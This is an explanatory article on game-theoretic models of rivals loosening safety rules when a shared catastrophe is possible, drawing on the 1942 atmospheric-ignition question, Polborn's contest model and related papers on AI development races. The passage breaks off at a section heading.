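# Racing to loosen safety rules: equilibria when a shared catastrophe is possible

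## Competing over safety rules: background and basic concepts

When rivals each set their own safety rules, one that relaxes its rules may gain an advantage while increasing a danger to everyone. The rivals may be states writing rules for their industries, regulators overseeing a sector, or firms setting limits on their own products. Each has to choose how far to relax its rules, given what the others are likely to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can be used to work out when such rivals keep their rules, when they all relax them somewhat, and when they drop them altogether.

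A shared catastrophe is a loss that hits every actor, whoever caused it. It need not be the end of the world. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models rivals who gradually relax their restrictions, and he applies the same reasoning to criminal gangs. Each gang gains an advantage by being more violent than its rivals, but past some level of violence the government may crack down on all of them.

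### The atmospheric ignition problem of 1942

An early case arose in 1942, when a small group of physicists was discussing the atomic bomb at Berkeley and Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and a hot enough fireball might start a self-sustaining reaction that spread. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed further experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Their colleague Hans Bethe estimated that the chance of such a reaction was very low, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

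A similar worry arose in Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the possibility that the Earth under his rule might become a "glowing star". Polborn counts this among the reasons Hitler did not pursue the bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes the German retreat largely to logistics, and Speer's recollection alone is hardly enough to support Polborn's claim.

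An actor's incentives depend on what it believes its rival is doing, and that belief can be badly out of date. Fear of a German bomb drove the American bomb project. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of the German project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton and Oppenheimer saw no option but to continue while they tried to quantify the risk of catastrophe. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up by then.

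The number is disputed. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project had the chance of vaporizing the earth exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this flatly: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also said in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that Compton never saw the calculations. Other work supports Bethe on the physics. Teller and two colleagues showed in 1946 that heated air loses energy through radiation faster than fusion supplies it. Wiescher and Langanke report that measurements at Oak Ridge in the following decade showed fusion to be even less likely than the three had assumed.

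But nobody had those measurements in 1942. Polborn points out that any one physical model of the explosion predicts either ignition or no ignition, so the uncertainty that matters is whether the physicists have picked the right model. No calculation within the model can show that the chance of having picked the wrong one is at most three in a million. Designers of an early hydrogen bomb, for example, treated one isotope of lithium as nearly inert, and the test released two and a half times the energy they had calculated. Similarly, a danger threshold, the degree of loosening at which the catastrophe occurs, has a definite location, and the probability describes the actors' uncertainty about where that is.

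### Regulatory competition and the race to the bottom

Rivalry over rules has a longer history in law and economics. In regulatory competition, lawmakers try to attract businesses by offering them better legal terms than other jurisdictions do, which depends on businesses being able to move. The standard example is American company law. New Jersey passed a liberal law in 1890, with low registration fees and taxes, and Delaware tried to copy it. That contest ended when Woodrow Wilson, as governor, tightened New Jersey's rules through seven statutes.

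Some scholars think such competition improves the law, because companies can pick the most efficient rules. Others see a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions undercut each other until standards are lower than any of them would have wanted. The evidence is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls the race a myth, because governments answer to voters as well as investors and few rules cost a firm enough to make it leave. In labour law, developing countries appear to compete mainly through lax enforcement rather than by changing their statutes. An actor's loosening level, written x, therefore has to cover enforcement as well as the written rules. A higher x means weaker rules and a stronger position in the contest.

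In the usual account of a race to the bottom, much of the harm falls on others. A state that weakens its clean-air law gets the factory, and the wind carries part of the smoke over the border. But an actor that loosens its safety rules would suffer the full force of a shared catastrophe, so even a selfish actor has some reason to be careful. Weighing that reason against the benefit of winning requires a calculation, for which we first define a few terms.

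### Best replies, equilibria and contests

An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff when the others' choices stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every actor is playing a best reply, so no actor can gain from a deviation, meaning a change in its own choice while all the others keep theirs. All the actors may still prefer another outcome that they cannot reach by changing their choices one at a time.

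A contest success function converts the strengths of the actors into chances of winning. The form most relevant here bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. It takes an actor's own strength to the power α and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all actors:

pᵢ = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

The exponent α measures how decisive the contest is. If one actor has loosened twice as far as its only rival, it wins two times in three when α = 1 and eight times in nine when α = 3. As α approaches zero, each actor's chance of winning approaches one half, whatever either does. As α grows without limit, even the slightest lead makes winning almost certain. Polborn points out that the fraction can equally represent each actor's share of a benefit divided among several actors.

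### A game with strict or loose rules

Two actors each choose between strict and loose rules. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe lowers each actor's payoff by 100. If both choose the same rules, each wins half the time. If only one loosens, it wins for sure. These odds follow Tullock's function with unlimited decisiveness. If both are strict, there is no risk of catastrophe. If one or both loosen, a catastrophe occurs with probability q. This is the loosest-actor rule, under which the risk depends only on the least restrained actor.

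Nobody collects a prize after a catastrophe, so an actor that loosens its rules alone expects 10 × (1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q. The other entries follow in the same way. Each cell gives the payoff to the actor choosing the row.

| | Rival strict | Rival loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 5 | −100q |
| **Loose** | 10 − 110q | 5 − 105q |

If a rival has already loosened its rules, a player that stays strict is certain to lose and is still fully exposed to the danger. Loosening as well improves its expected payoff by 5 − 5q, which is positive whenever q, the chance of catastrophe, is below 1. Loosening is therefore the best reply to a loose rival, even when the chance of catastrophe is one in two, because staying strict would not make catastrophe any less likely.

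Against a strict rival, loosening raises an actor's chance of winning from a half to one, a gain worth 5. But with probability q, the actor forfeits the 10 it would have won and also loses 100. Strict is therefore a best reply to strict only if q × (10 + 100) is at least 5, which means q must be at least 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. Below that threshold, loosening is the better reply.

| Payoff to an actor when | q = 2% | q = 10% |
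|---|---|---|
| it alone loosens | 7.8 | −1 |
| both stay strict | 5 | 5 |
| both loosen | 2.9 | −5.5 |
| it alone stays strict | −2 | −10 |

At 2 per cent the two actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by loosening its rules, whatever the other does, so both loosen, although both would have preferred joint restraint (5 against 2.9). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this order of payoffs, from best to worst: acting selfishly alone, mutual cooperation, mutual selfishness, and cooperating alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, tried such a game on two colleagues in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom gains by confessing even though both would be better off if both kept silent.

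The waste grows as q rises toward the threshold. When q is just under 4.5 per cent, each actor's expected payoff is about 0.2 if both loosen their rules, compared with 5 if both show restraint, and neither can recover the loss by tightening alone.

At 10 per cent the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, gives the everyday example of group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium and the best outcome for both actors. Mutual loosening is also an equilibrium, because an actor who expects the other to loosen does best to loosen too.

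The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each actor would break a promise of restraint even if it fully trusted the other, so only a change in the payoffs helps. In the stag hunt, confidence that the rival will stay strict is enough, but that confidence may be hard to establish. In Mukherjee's payoff table for the stag hunt, a hare hunter earns the same whatever the other hunter does. Here, a loosener gets −1 against a strict rival and −5.5 against a loose one, so even an actor that plans to loosen wants its rival to stay strict, and has good reason to promise restraint to encourage this.

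Mukherjee also remarks that real situations are often hard to assign to one game or the other. In the example, one reason is that a value of q separates the two games, and the actors cannot observe q.

### What moves the line between the two games

The 4.5 per cent threshold depends on the stakes. Let π be the prize ratio, the value of winning divided by the loss in a catastrophe. Strict is a best reply to strict when the risk q is at least π / (2 + 2π), which gives 4.5 per cent for the example's π = 0.1. The threshold rises to 25 per cent for an actor that values winning as much as it fears catastrophe (π = 1), and falls to about 0.5 per cent for one that fears catastrophe a hundred times as much as it values winning (π = 0.01).

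The same formula can be applied to Compton's position. Buck quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind, and Polborn equates that attitude with a prize ratio of zero. A limit of three in a million implies a ratio slightly above zero. If the bomb turned an even contest into certain victory, an actor with that limit would value victory at roughly six millionths of the loss from catastrophe. That is a very low value for someone to place on victory in the middle of a world war, which is another reason to doubt Buck's figure.

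Decisiveness also matters, because the more a lead counts, the more dangerous the technology has to be before rivals choose restraint. If a lone loosener wins only two times in three, as with a doubled strength and α = 1, the gain from loosening shrinks, and a risk of about 1.6 per cent is enough to make restraint a best reply to restraint. With α = 3, the required risk rises to about 3.6 per cent.

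### What the example leaves out

Most real rules can be loosened by degrees, so two settings are too few to describe them. For example, a regulator can shorten a testing period by a week, and a firm can lift one restriction out of twenty. Loosening slightly more than a rival slightly raises both the chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe, though not necessarily at the same rate. A game with only strict and loose settings cannot show whether the actors might all settle at the same intermediate level, looser than what they know to be safe but stricter than having no rules.

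The two-by-two table also shows little about unequal actors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which selfish play is dominant for only one side, and the other side behaves selfishly because it knows this. Suppose one government puts q at 2 per cent and its rival puts it at 10. The first loosens whatever its rival does. The second expects this and loosens too, because loosening gives it −5.5 and holding firm gives it −10, even though it regards the outcome as a disaster. When rules can be loosened by degrees, the table cannot show how far one eager actor can lead the others to loosen theirs.

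Adding actors to the table gives a tentative answer. With ten actors, one that loosens its rules alone raises its chance of winning from one in ten to certainty, and the risk needed to deter it rises to about 8 per cent. This result assumes that any lead wins outright, and it may not hold in a less decisive contest.

The model leaves out time, since the two actors choose only once and at the same moment. Real rivals watch each other and learn about the danger as they go. The measurements at Oak Ridge, for example, came about a decade after Teller's question. Rivals can also respond to each other's looser rules by loosening their own. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's past choices, so restraint that would collapse in a single round may hold.

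## The basic model: when a common partial loosening holds

Polborn's model replaces the two settings of the earlier example, strict and loose, with a continuous scale. Each of N actors (two or more) simultaneously chooses a loosening level x between zero and a maximum x̄, where no restrictions remain. Polborn interprets x as the weapon's yield in the case of the atomic bomb, and as how much a system may do independently in the case of AI. The only drawback of tight rules is that they weaken an actor's position in the contest.

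The actors do not know where on this scale the danger threshold lies, but they agree on the probability F(x) that it lies at or below x. F is zero up to some level that everyone knows to be safe and rises from there. Polborn assumes that F(x̄) is less than one, so even an unrestricted technology may be harmless.

The catastrophe happens if any one actor's level reaches the threshold, so the loosest-actor rule applies here as well. Economists call this rule a weakest-link technology. Jack Hirshleifer found in 1983 that people supply considerably more of a public good under it than in the standard case. Polborn's actors have less reason for restraint than Hirshleifer's, because they are also competing for a prize.

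If no catastrophe occurs, Tullock's contest function decides who wins, with each actor's x as its strength. Polborn sets the payoff at −1 for a catastrophe, π for surviving and winning, and 0 for surviving and losing. With p for an actor's chance of winning, this gives:

expected payoff = [1 − F(max x)] · p · π − F(max x)

The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of both surviving and winning, and the second is the loss from catastrophe multiplied by its probability. An actor with π = 0.1 will accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk only if doing so raises its chance of surviving and winning by at least ten percentage points.

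Figures from Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, help show how large a given value of π is. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, and a government values its citizens' lives at that rate, π = 0.1 means that it values victory at $1 million per citizen. That is more than ten times annual output per person, so such a government is already very eager to win. A firm that counts only its own losses may have a much higher π, because its owners can lose no more than the firm is worth in a catastrophe.

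### Why all actors end at the same level

Suppose one actor is stricter than the loosest. If it loosens its rules a little, without overtaking the loosest actor, max x stays the same and so does the chance of catastrophe. But its strength rises, and with it the chance of winning. In symbols, its expected payoff changes with its own xᵢ at the rate

[1 − F(max x)] · π · α · xᵢ^(α−1) · (sum of the others' x^α) / (sum of everyone's x^α)²

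and every factor in this expression is positive. The actor therefore gains from each further step until it has caught up. Whenever levels differ, at least one actor has a profitable deviation, so the outcome cannot be a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose two actors have π = 0.1 and α = 3, and the looser one's level carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A rival at half that level wins one time in nine and has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.09. If it catches up, it wins half the time and its expected payoff is −0.055, which is still a loss but a smaller one.

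The proof works even if the actors value winning very differently, as long as each has a π above zero. An actor with π = 0, as in Polborn's reading of Compton, gains nothing by catching up and could stay behind. The proof also assumes some chance of survival, since nobody can collect a prize if catastrophe is certain. It covers only pure strategies, in which each actor picks one level instead of choosing at random among several.

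Full loosening is always an equilibrium in this model. If every other actor has dropped every restriction, the chance of catastrophe is already F(x̄), and one that keeps some of its rules only reduces its own chance of winning. This is true for any α, any positive π and any F that leaves some chance of survival.

In Polborn's model, all the risk comes from rivalry, because a sole developer would stay at the safe level. It wins the prize whatever it does, so its expected payoff is [1 − F(x)] · π − F(x), which is highest where F is zero.

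### When no looser level pays

Now suppose all actors have loosened to the same level x̂, somewhere short of the maximum. No actor wants to tighten its rules alone, because that would cost it strength without making anyone safer. The common level is therefore an equilibrium if no actor gains by moving to a looser level y:

[1 − F(x̂)] · π/N − F(x̂) ≥ [1 − F(y)] · π · y^α / [(N − 1)x̂^α + y^α] − F(y), for every y > x̂

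The left side is an actor's expected payoff if everyone stays at x̂ and each wins with probability 1/N. The right side is its expected payoff if it alone moves to y. The π in this condition is the most eager actor's, since any deviation that tempts another actor tempts that one too.

A common partial loosening holds if a deviator's move to any looser level would raise the chance of catastrophe by at least π times as much as it would raise the deviator's chance of surviving and winning.

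### The local test and the survival elasticity

Polborn also derives a test for very small steps. It is easiest to follow if we write the same payoff as a product:

expected payoff = [1 − F(max x)] · (1 + pπ) − 1

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the actor's stake in surviving, which is the loss of 1 that it avoids plus the prize it can expect. When the loosest actor loosens further, its chance of survival falls and its stake rises. The actor gains from this step if its stake rises by a larger percentage than its chance of survival falls.

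The survival elasticity ε(x) is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by one per cent. It equals x · F′(x) / [1 − F(x)], where F′(x) is the slope of F. In Polborn's illustration, the chance of survival falls from 0.6 at x = 100 to 0.588 at x = 101. This is a 2 per cent fall, so ε is about 2.

The growth of the stake depends on the contest. When all actors are level, loosening by one per cent raises an actor's chance of winning by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With two actors and α = 3, this is 0.75 of a point. Multiplying by π turns the better odds into prize value, and dividing by the existing stake, 1 + π/N, turns that into a percentage. A common level x can be an equilibrium only if:

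[(N − 1)/N²] · απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

The fraction (N − 1)/N² is an actor's chance of winning, 1/N, multiplied by its chance of losing, (N − 1)/N. It is large when the result is uncertain, because a small lead then changes the chance of winning most. The exponent α measures how strongly a lead affects that chance, and π measures how much the actor cares about winning. The divisor 1 + π/N slightly lowers the left side, because an actor that expects part of the prize has more to lose in a catastrophe.

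If a common loosening passes this test, no actor gains from a small step away from it. With two actors, neither gains from a big jump either, provided that the survival elasticity does not fall as rules loosen. The further an actor moves ahead, the less each extra per cent adds to its chance of winning, while the proportional loss in survival stays at least as large. With more than two actors, an actor can gain from a big jump even where it would not gain from a small step, because each starts with less than an even chance of winning and its odds improve fastest as it approaches an even chance.

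### Two actors and a risk that rises in proportion

Polborn's worked example makes the risk proportional to the loosening level, so F(x) = γx for some constant γ. The survival elasticity is then F/(1 − F), which is the odds of catastrophe. With two actors, π = 0.1 and α = 3, the left side of the test is 0.25 × 0.3 / 1.05, or about 0.071. The odds of catastrophe must therefore be at least 0.071 to 1, a probability of about 6.7 per cent.

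Any common level of loosening with a catastrophe risk of 6.7 per cent or more is an equilibrium. At safer levels, each actor gains by loosening further alone. The table shows what happens when one actor loosens 10 per cent more than the common level, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent.

| Risk at the common level | Each actor's payoff if both stay | Payoff to one that loosens 10% further alone |
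|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0185 | 0.0222 |
| 6.7% | −0.0200 | −0.0204 |
| 10% | −0.0550 | −0.0592 |

At a risk of 3 per cent, the side that deviates gains and its rival's payoff falls to 0.0085. The rival can raise its payoff to 0.0154 by catching up, but both sides are then worse off than before the deviation. At a risk of 6.7 per cent, the extra risk from deviating just outweighs the better odds of winning.

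In this equilibrium each actor's expected payoff is −0.02. Its half share in the prize is worth 0.047 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and its expected loss from catastrophe is 0.067. Losing the prize with no risk of catastrophe would give it 0, so each actor would rather give up the prize in return for safety. But it cannot make that trade alone, because if it gives up the contest while its rival changes nothing, the risk remains 6.7 per cent and its expected payoff drops to −0.067.

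Other models lead to the same predicament. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. They enter a "suicide region" where they deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Polborn later reached a similar result with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms in a sufficiently crowded market race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

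### How decisiveness changes the result

Raising α with π fixed at 0.1 gives the following equilibria. The third column shows the risk at the strictest common level that can hold, and the last column assumes that the actors settle there.

| α | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Lowest equilibrium risk | Each actor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2.3% | 0.026 |
| 3 | 57% | 6.7% | −0.02 |
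| 10 | 72% | 19.2% | −0.15 |
| 30 | 95% | 41.7% | −0.39 |
| 42 | 98% | 50% | −0.48 |

The payoff turns negative once α exceeds 2.1. If the actors valued the prize less, they would take less risk but also gain less from taking it, so the payoff would still turn negative at an α of about 2.

If full loosening carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, no restraint remains once α reaches 42. A 50 per cent risk means the odds of catastrophe at the maximum are 1 to 1, so ε never exceeds 1, and the left side of the test also reaches 1 at α = 42. If the contest is even more decisive, each actor gains by loosening from any common level below the maximum, and full loosening is the only equilibrium.

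Polborn proves more generally that if the actors value winning at all, however little, there is some α beyond which every one of them drops all its rules. The proof is sound, but that α may be very large. With π = 0.01 instead of 0.1, restraint in the example survives until α is about 400, when a lead of one per cent would win the contest 98 per cent of the time. Few real contests are so sensitive, so actors who care little about winning are safer than Polborn's statement might suggest, except where a tiny lead is almost certain to win.

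Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use different assumptions and also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, states trade safety for performance and may be unsure of each other's capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same effect in a model where three AI labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on research that makes their systems more capable. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the baseline and 49 per cent when the contest is half as decisive. When it is twice as decisive, the labs put as much computing power as they can into research, and the chance is 81 per cent. The baseline is an assumed scenario, so these figures illustrate the effect of decisiveness and are not forecasts.

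### How the shape of the risk matters

The constant γ does not affect the risk of catastrophe in Polborn's example. If the actors know that a technology has become twice as dangerous per unit of loosening, they loosen half as far, and the risk stays at 6.7 per cent. The risk is unchanged because the contest depends only on the ratio between the actors' levels, and ε depends only on the odds of catastrophe.

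That result depends on the risk being proportional to x. If the risk rose with the square of x, the survival elasticity would be twice the odds of catastrophe, and the lowest equilibrium risk at α = 3 would fall to 3.4 per cent. At the same overall risk, further loosening would add more danger than in the proportional case, so there would be less incentive to loosen further.

The example also gives an actor with completely safe rules a strength of zero, so it loses to any rival that has loosened at all. This is harsh, since safe products often compete quite well. If instead the known safe level gives a strength of 1, and each further unit of loosening adds ten percentage points of risk, then loosening by one per cent from the safe level reduces the chance of survival by 0.1 per cent. At α = 3 it raises the stake by only 0.071 per cent, so both actors can hold at the safe level, with no risk.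 This remains possible until α exceeds 4.2. At α = 30, the lowest equilibrium risk is 36 per cent, not very far from Polborn's 41.7.

Polborn's general assumptions exclude this case. He requires the slope of F to change smoothly, so it starts from zero at the edge of the safe region. The first small step beyond that edge then adds almost no risk but immediately improves the odds of winning, so complete restraint never holds between rivals with any interest in the prize. If the danger begins abruptly at a known point, complete restraint is possible, so a sharply defined limit may be easier to keep than a gradual one.

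### If loosening has a cost

In the main model, an actor can relax its rules for free. Polborn also considers the case where x is an investment, such as spending on a dangerous technology. Every actor would then pay for each step, and the loosest actor would also have to weigh the added risk. He argues that actors who value winning about equally would still choose exactly the same level, and that the most eager of them would still determine whether that level holds. Those who value winning much less might stop at a lower level. If a further step costs enough, even a very decisive contest would no longer force everyone to the maximum. Polborn expects his main results to hold otherwise, but he argues this in words and does not work out the version with costs.

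At the 6.7 per cent equilibrium in the example, an actor that has fallen slightly behind gains about 0.0007 by loosening one per cent, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. A direct cost smaller than this gain leaves the pressure to catch up in place. For a government that values each life at $10 million, 0.0007 corresponds to $7,000 per citizen, and hardly any spending on technology comes near that. A direct cost matters more when the catastrophe is less severe, such as a crackdown on criminal gangs.

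Loosening can also save an actor money, because safety measures are usually expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), players pay for safety as well as for performance. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed and safety draw on the same limited resources, so moving faster leaves less for safety. An actor that saves money by loosening has a reason to loosen even without a rival. With such savings, Polborn's careful sole developer would accept some risk.

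### If the prize grows or speed has value

In Polborn's model, the prize is worth the same whoever wins it and however loose the rules are. This assumption suits a war or a fight over territory better than a new technology, because a more powerful product may be worth more to its owner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that when two firms advance equally, both earn higher profits at no direct cost. A firm that holds back therefore gives up profit even if its rival holds back too.

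Polborn's test is easy to adapt to a prize that grows as the rules loosen. Suppose that loosening by one per cent also raises the value of winning by one per cent, and that π is 0.1 at the level the actors reach. Two rivals with α = 3 then settle at a risk of 10.6 per cent or more, compared with 6.7 per cent for a fixed prize. But a sole developer, which would accept no risk for a fixed prize, would now accept 8.3 per cent, so most of the danger in this version would exist without a contest.

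Rivalry plays a larger part in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits grow with its own technology, but a disaster would end them permanently. For one set of parameters, firms with fixed market shares stop once the cumulative chance of disaster reaches 22 per cent, but if a technological lead also wins market share, they continue until it reaches 78 per cent. Both papers cast doubt on Polborn's conclusion that a single developer would be safe, although competition still adds danger in both.

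In Polborn's model, an actor also gains nothing from having the technology a year earlier, except through a better chance of winning. Gan discounts later payoffs at 3 per cent a year, so speed has value in itself. In his baseline, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. Some risk would remain because the labs would eventually lose more from further delay than they gained from the added safety.

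If the labs chose separately but speed did not affect who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline would be 12 per cent. The contest therefore seems to explain most of the difference between 75 and 6 per cent. However, Gan set the contest's decisiveness to make the labs race as fast as his scenario assumes, so its large role was partly built in. He also shows that the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference if the calculation first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds. Impatience alone explains little of the racing in either calculation.

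### If risks add up across actors

Polborn's results depend more on the loosest-actor rule than on any other assumption. The rule fits a danger with one threshold for everybody, which is why *Racing to Ruin* uses it too. But if each actor can independently cause a disaster, a second loose actor raises the risk, and an actor that tightens its rules makes everyone somewhat safer whatever its rivals do.

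This can change the kind of game the actors are playing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a meeting about AI systems that build their own successors, where some participants framed the decision to start such a process as a prisoner's dilemma and others argued that the framing was inaccurate. In the earlier table with strict and loose rules, a 10 per cent risk produced a stag hunt, because an actor facing a loose rival did best to loosen too. If each loose actor instead brings its own independent 10 per cent risk, loosening against a loose rival yields −15 and staying strict yields −10. Strict rules are then the best reply to either choice, so the bad equilibrium disappears. With independent risks, the game is a stag hunt only when each risk is between 4.5 and 4.8 per cent, and below that it is still a prisoner's dilemma.

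On the continuous scale, the proof that all actors end at the same level fails. Catching up now adds to the total risk, so an actor that cares less about winning may prefer to stay behind. Full loosening is no longer always an equilibrium either, because an actor that tightens its rules alone gives up some strength but gains some safety.

Independent risks can still leave the actors in more danger than the loosest-actor rule does. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* uses them as its base case and multiplies the players' separate chances of causing no disaster. It also considers a version in which only the winner of the contest can cause one. Putting both rules into Polborn's example, with two actors, π = 0.1 and a 50 per cent risk from any one actor that has loosened fully, gives these results:

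| What determines the risk | Risk at a common level that holds, α = 1 | The same, α = 3 | Does full loosening hold at α = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loosest actor | 2.3% or more | 6.7% or more | Yes |
| Each actor independently | 4.6% | None holds | No |
| The winner only | 4.3% | 12% | No |

At α = 1 the total risk roughly doubles when the actors' risks are independent, because each actor still stops loosening when a further step would no longer benefit it, but there are now two sources of danger. Gan instead assumes that at any common level the labs together carry the same total hazard however many there are, so each adds only its share. That version gives 4.5 per cent, nearly the same.

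With independent risks and α = 3, no common level of loosening is an equilibrium. At the only common level where neither actor gains from a small change, each has an expected payoff of −0.085. An actor could raise this to −0.067 by withdrawing from the contest, because it would no longer add to the danger. Under the loosest-actor rule, withdrawing does not reduce the danger, and both actors stay in the contest even though each expects a loss.

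Which rule applies depends on the danger. A leak or an explosion can happen at one laboratory and not at another, so each careless laboratory adds to the total risk. Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere depended on a fact about nitrogen that was the same for every country, so a second bomb of the same yield would not have added to the risk.

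## Which actors have the strongest incentive to loosen further

A common level of loosening is stable only if no actor gains by loosening further alone. Some actors want to win more than others, so each has its own threshold for doing so. Polborn proves that the only threshold that matters is that of the most eager actor, the one with the highest prize ratio.

Suppose all the actors stand at the same level and one of them considers a looser one. Let G be the change in its chance of surviving and winning, and R the added chance of catastrophe. The step pays if

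π × G > R

All the actors start from the same position, so G and R are the same whoever takes the step. Looser rules add danger, so R is positive, and the step can benefit an actor only if G is positive too. When G is positive, a higher π makes the left side larger. Therefore, if a step doesn't benefit the most eager actor, it doesn't benefit any actor.

One eager actor can greatly raise the risk of catastrophe. Take two actors with α = 3 and a risk that rises in proportion to x. If both have π = 0.01, they can be in equilibrium at a catastrophe risk of 0.74 per cent. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, the lowest equilibrium risk is 6.7 per cent, the same as if both had π = 0.1. The cautious actor's expected payoff falls from −0.002 to −0.062. It still loosens ninefold, because at its old level it would win only one time in 730 and the risk of catastrophe would be no lower.

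In this model, persuading an actor to care less about winning helps only if that actor is the most eager one. Even then, it helps only until the actor's ratio falls to that of the next most eager, which then becomes the one that would break away.

### Where a high prize ratio comes from

An actor's ratio of prize to loss, π, can be high because the prize is large or because the actor's own loss is small. A firm worth $100 billion might double in value by winning and be worth nothing after a catastrophe. Unless the firm is liable for harm to others, its π is 1, however large that harm is. Two such firms with α = 3 can hold their safety rules where they are only if the risk of catastrophe is at least 33 per cent. If the firm's only rival were an equally strong government with a π of 0.1, the minimum would still be 33 per cent, because the firm's higher ratio determines it.

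Governments may also differ in how much weight they give to the loss. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies would try harder than autocracies to avoid a disaster, since they tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. That tendency is not direct evidence about accidents with new technology. In their model, a democracy facing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, much as Polborn's cautious actor follows the eager one. But the risk in their model depends on how bad a disaster would be for states on average. Either state may win, and the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a careful state still reduces it somewhat.

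A low private estimate of the danger has a similar effect to a high prize ratio. Polborn gives all his actors the same F, but each could apply his test to its own estimate. Suppose two actors have π = 0.1 and α = 3, but one, the optimist, thinks any given level is half as dangerous as the other does. The optimist is willing to stop only at the level where it estimates the risk at 6.7 per cent. The pessimist estimates the risk there at 13.3 per cent and expects a payoff of −0.09, but it follows anyway. An actor with the pessimist's estimate would need a π of about 0.23 to push the common level that far.

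This makes honest mistakes dangerous. If several equally eager actors estimate the risk independently, the one with the lowest estimate sets the level and is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger. It could correct for this by noticing that all its rivals put the risk higher, but they have a reason to exaggerate the danger if doing so might slow a competitor down.

### When one actor is stronger

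In Polborn's model, actors that adopt the same rules have the same chance of winning, but real rivals may differ in skill, money or equipment. Suppose that one of two actors would win 80 per cent of the time under equal rules, which is equivalent to multiplying its strength term x^α by four. Whichever actor has stricter rules still gains by loosening them to match its rival's, so in equilibrium both have equally loose rules.

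When the two actors are level, loosening by one per cent raises either actor's chance of winning by 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48 of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 in an even contest, so a small lead is less useful to both.

The weaker actor deviates first because it has less to lose. With π = 0.1, the stronger actor's stake in surviving is 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08 and the weaker actor's is 1.02, so the same gain is a larger proportion of the weaker actor's stake. If only small steps were possible, the stronger actor would have no incentive to loosen further once the risk reached 4.3 per cent, but the weaker actor would still have one until it reached 4.5 per cent.

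Larger steps raise the figure a little. At a common risk of 4.6 per cent, the weaker actor loses slightly by loosening one per cent, but it gains about 0.0005 by loosening by a third. That step lifts its chance of winning from 20 to about 37 per cent. The stronger actor already has better than even odds and gains nothing from a big jump. Checking steps of every size gives these results for α = 3 and π = 0.1:

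| Stronger actor's chance of winning under equal rules | Lowest equilibrium risk, small steps only | Lowest equilibrium risk, steps of any size | Weaker actor's most tempting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 6.7% | Very small |
| 60% | 6.5% | 6.5% | Very small |
| 80% | 4.5% | 4.7% | About a third looser |
| 90% | 2.6% | 3.4% | Almost twice as loose |

A dominant leader therefore allows more restraint here, even though the weaker actor is more tempted to deviate. Being weaker also matters fairly little at this prize ratio. In the 80 per cent case, the stronger actor would deviate first if its π were 0.115 instead of 0.1.

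### Enmity and the winner's precautions

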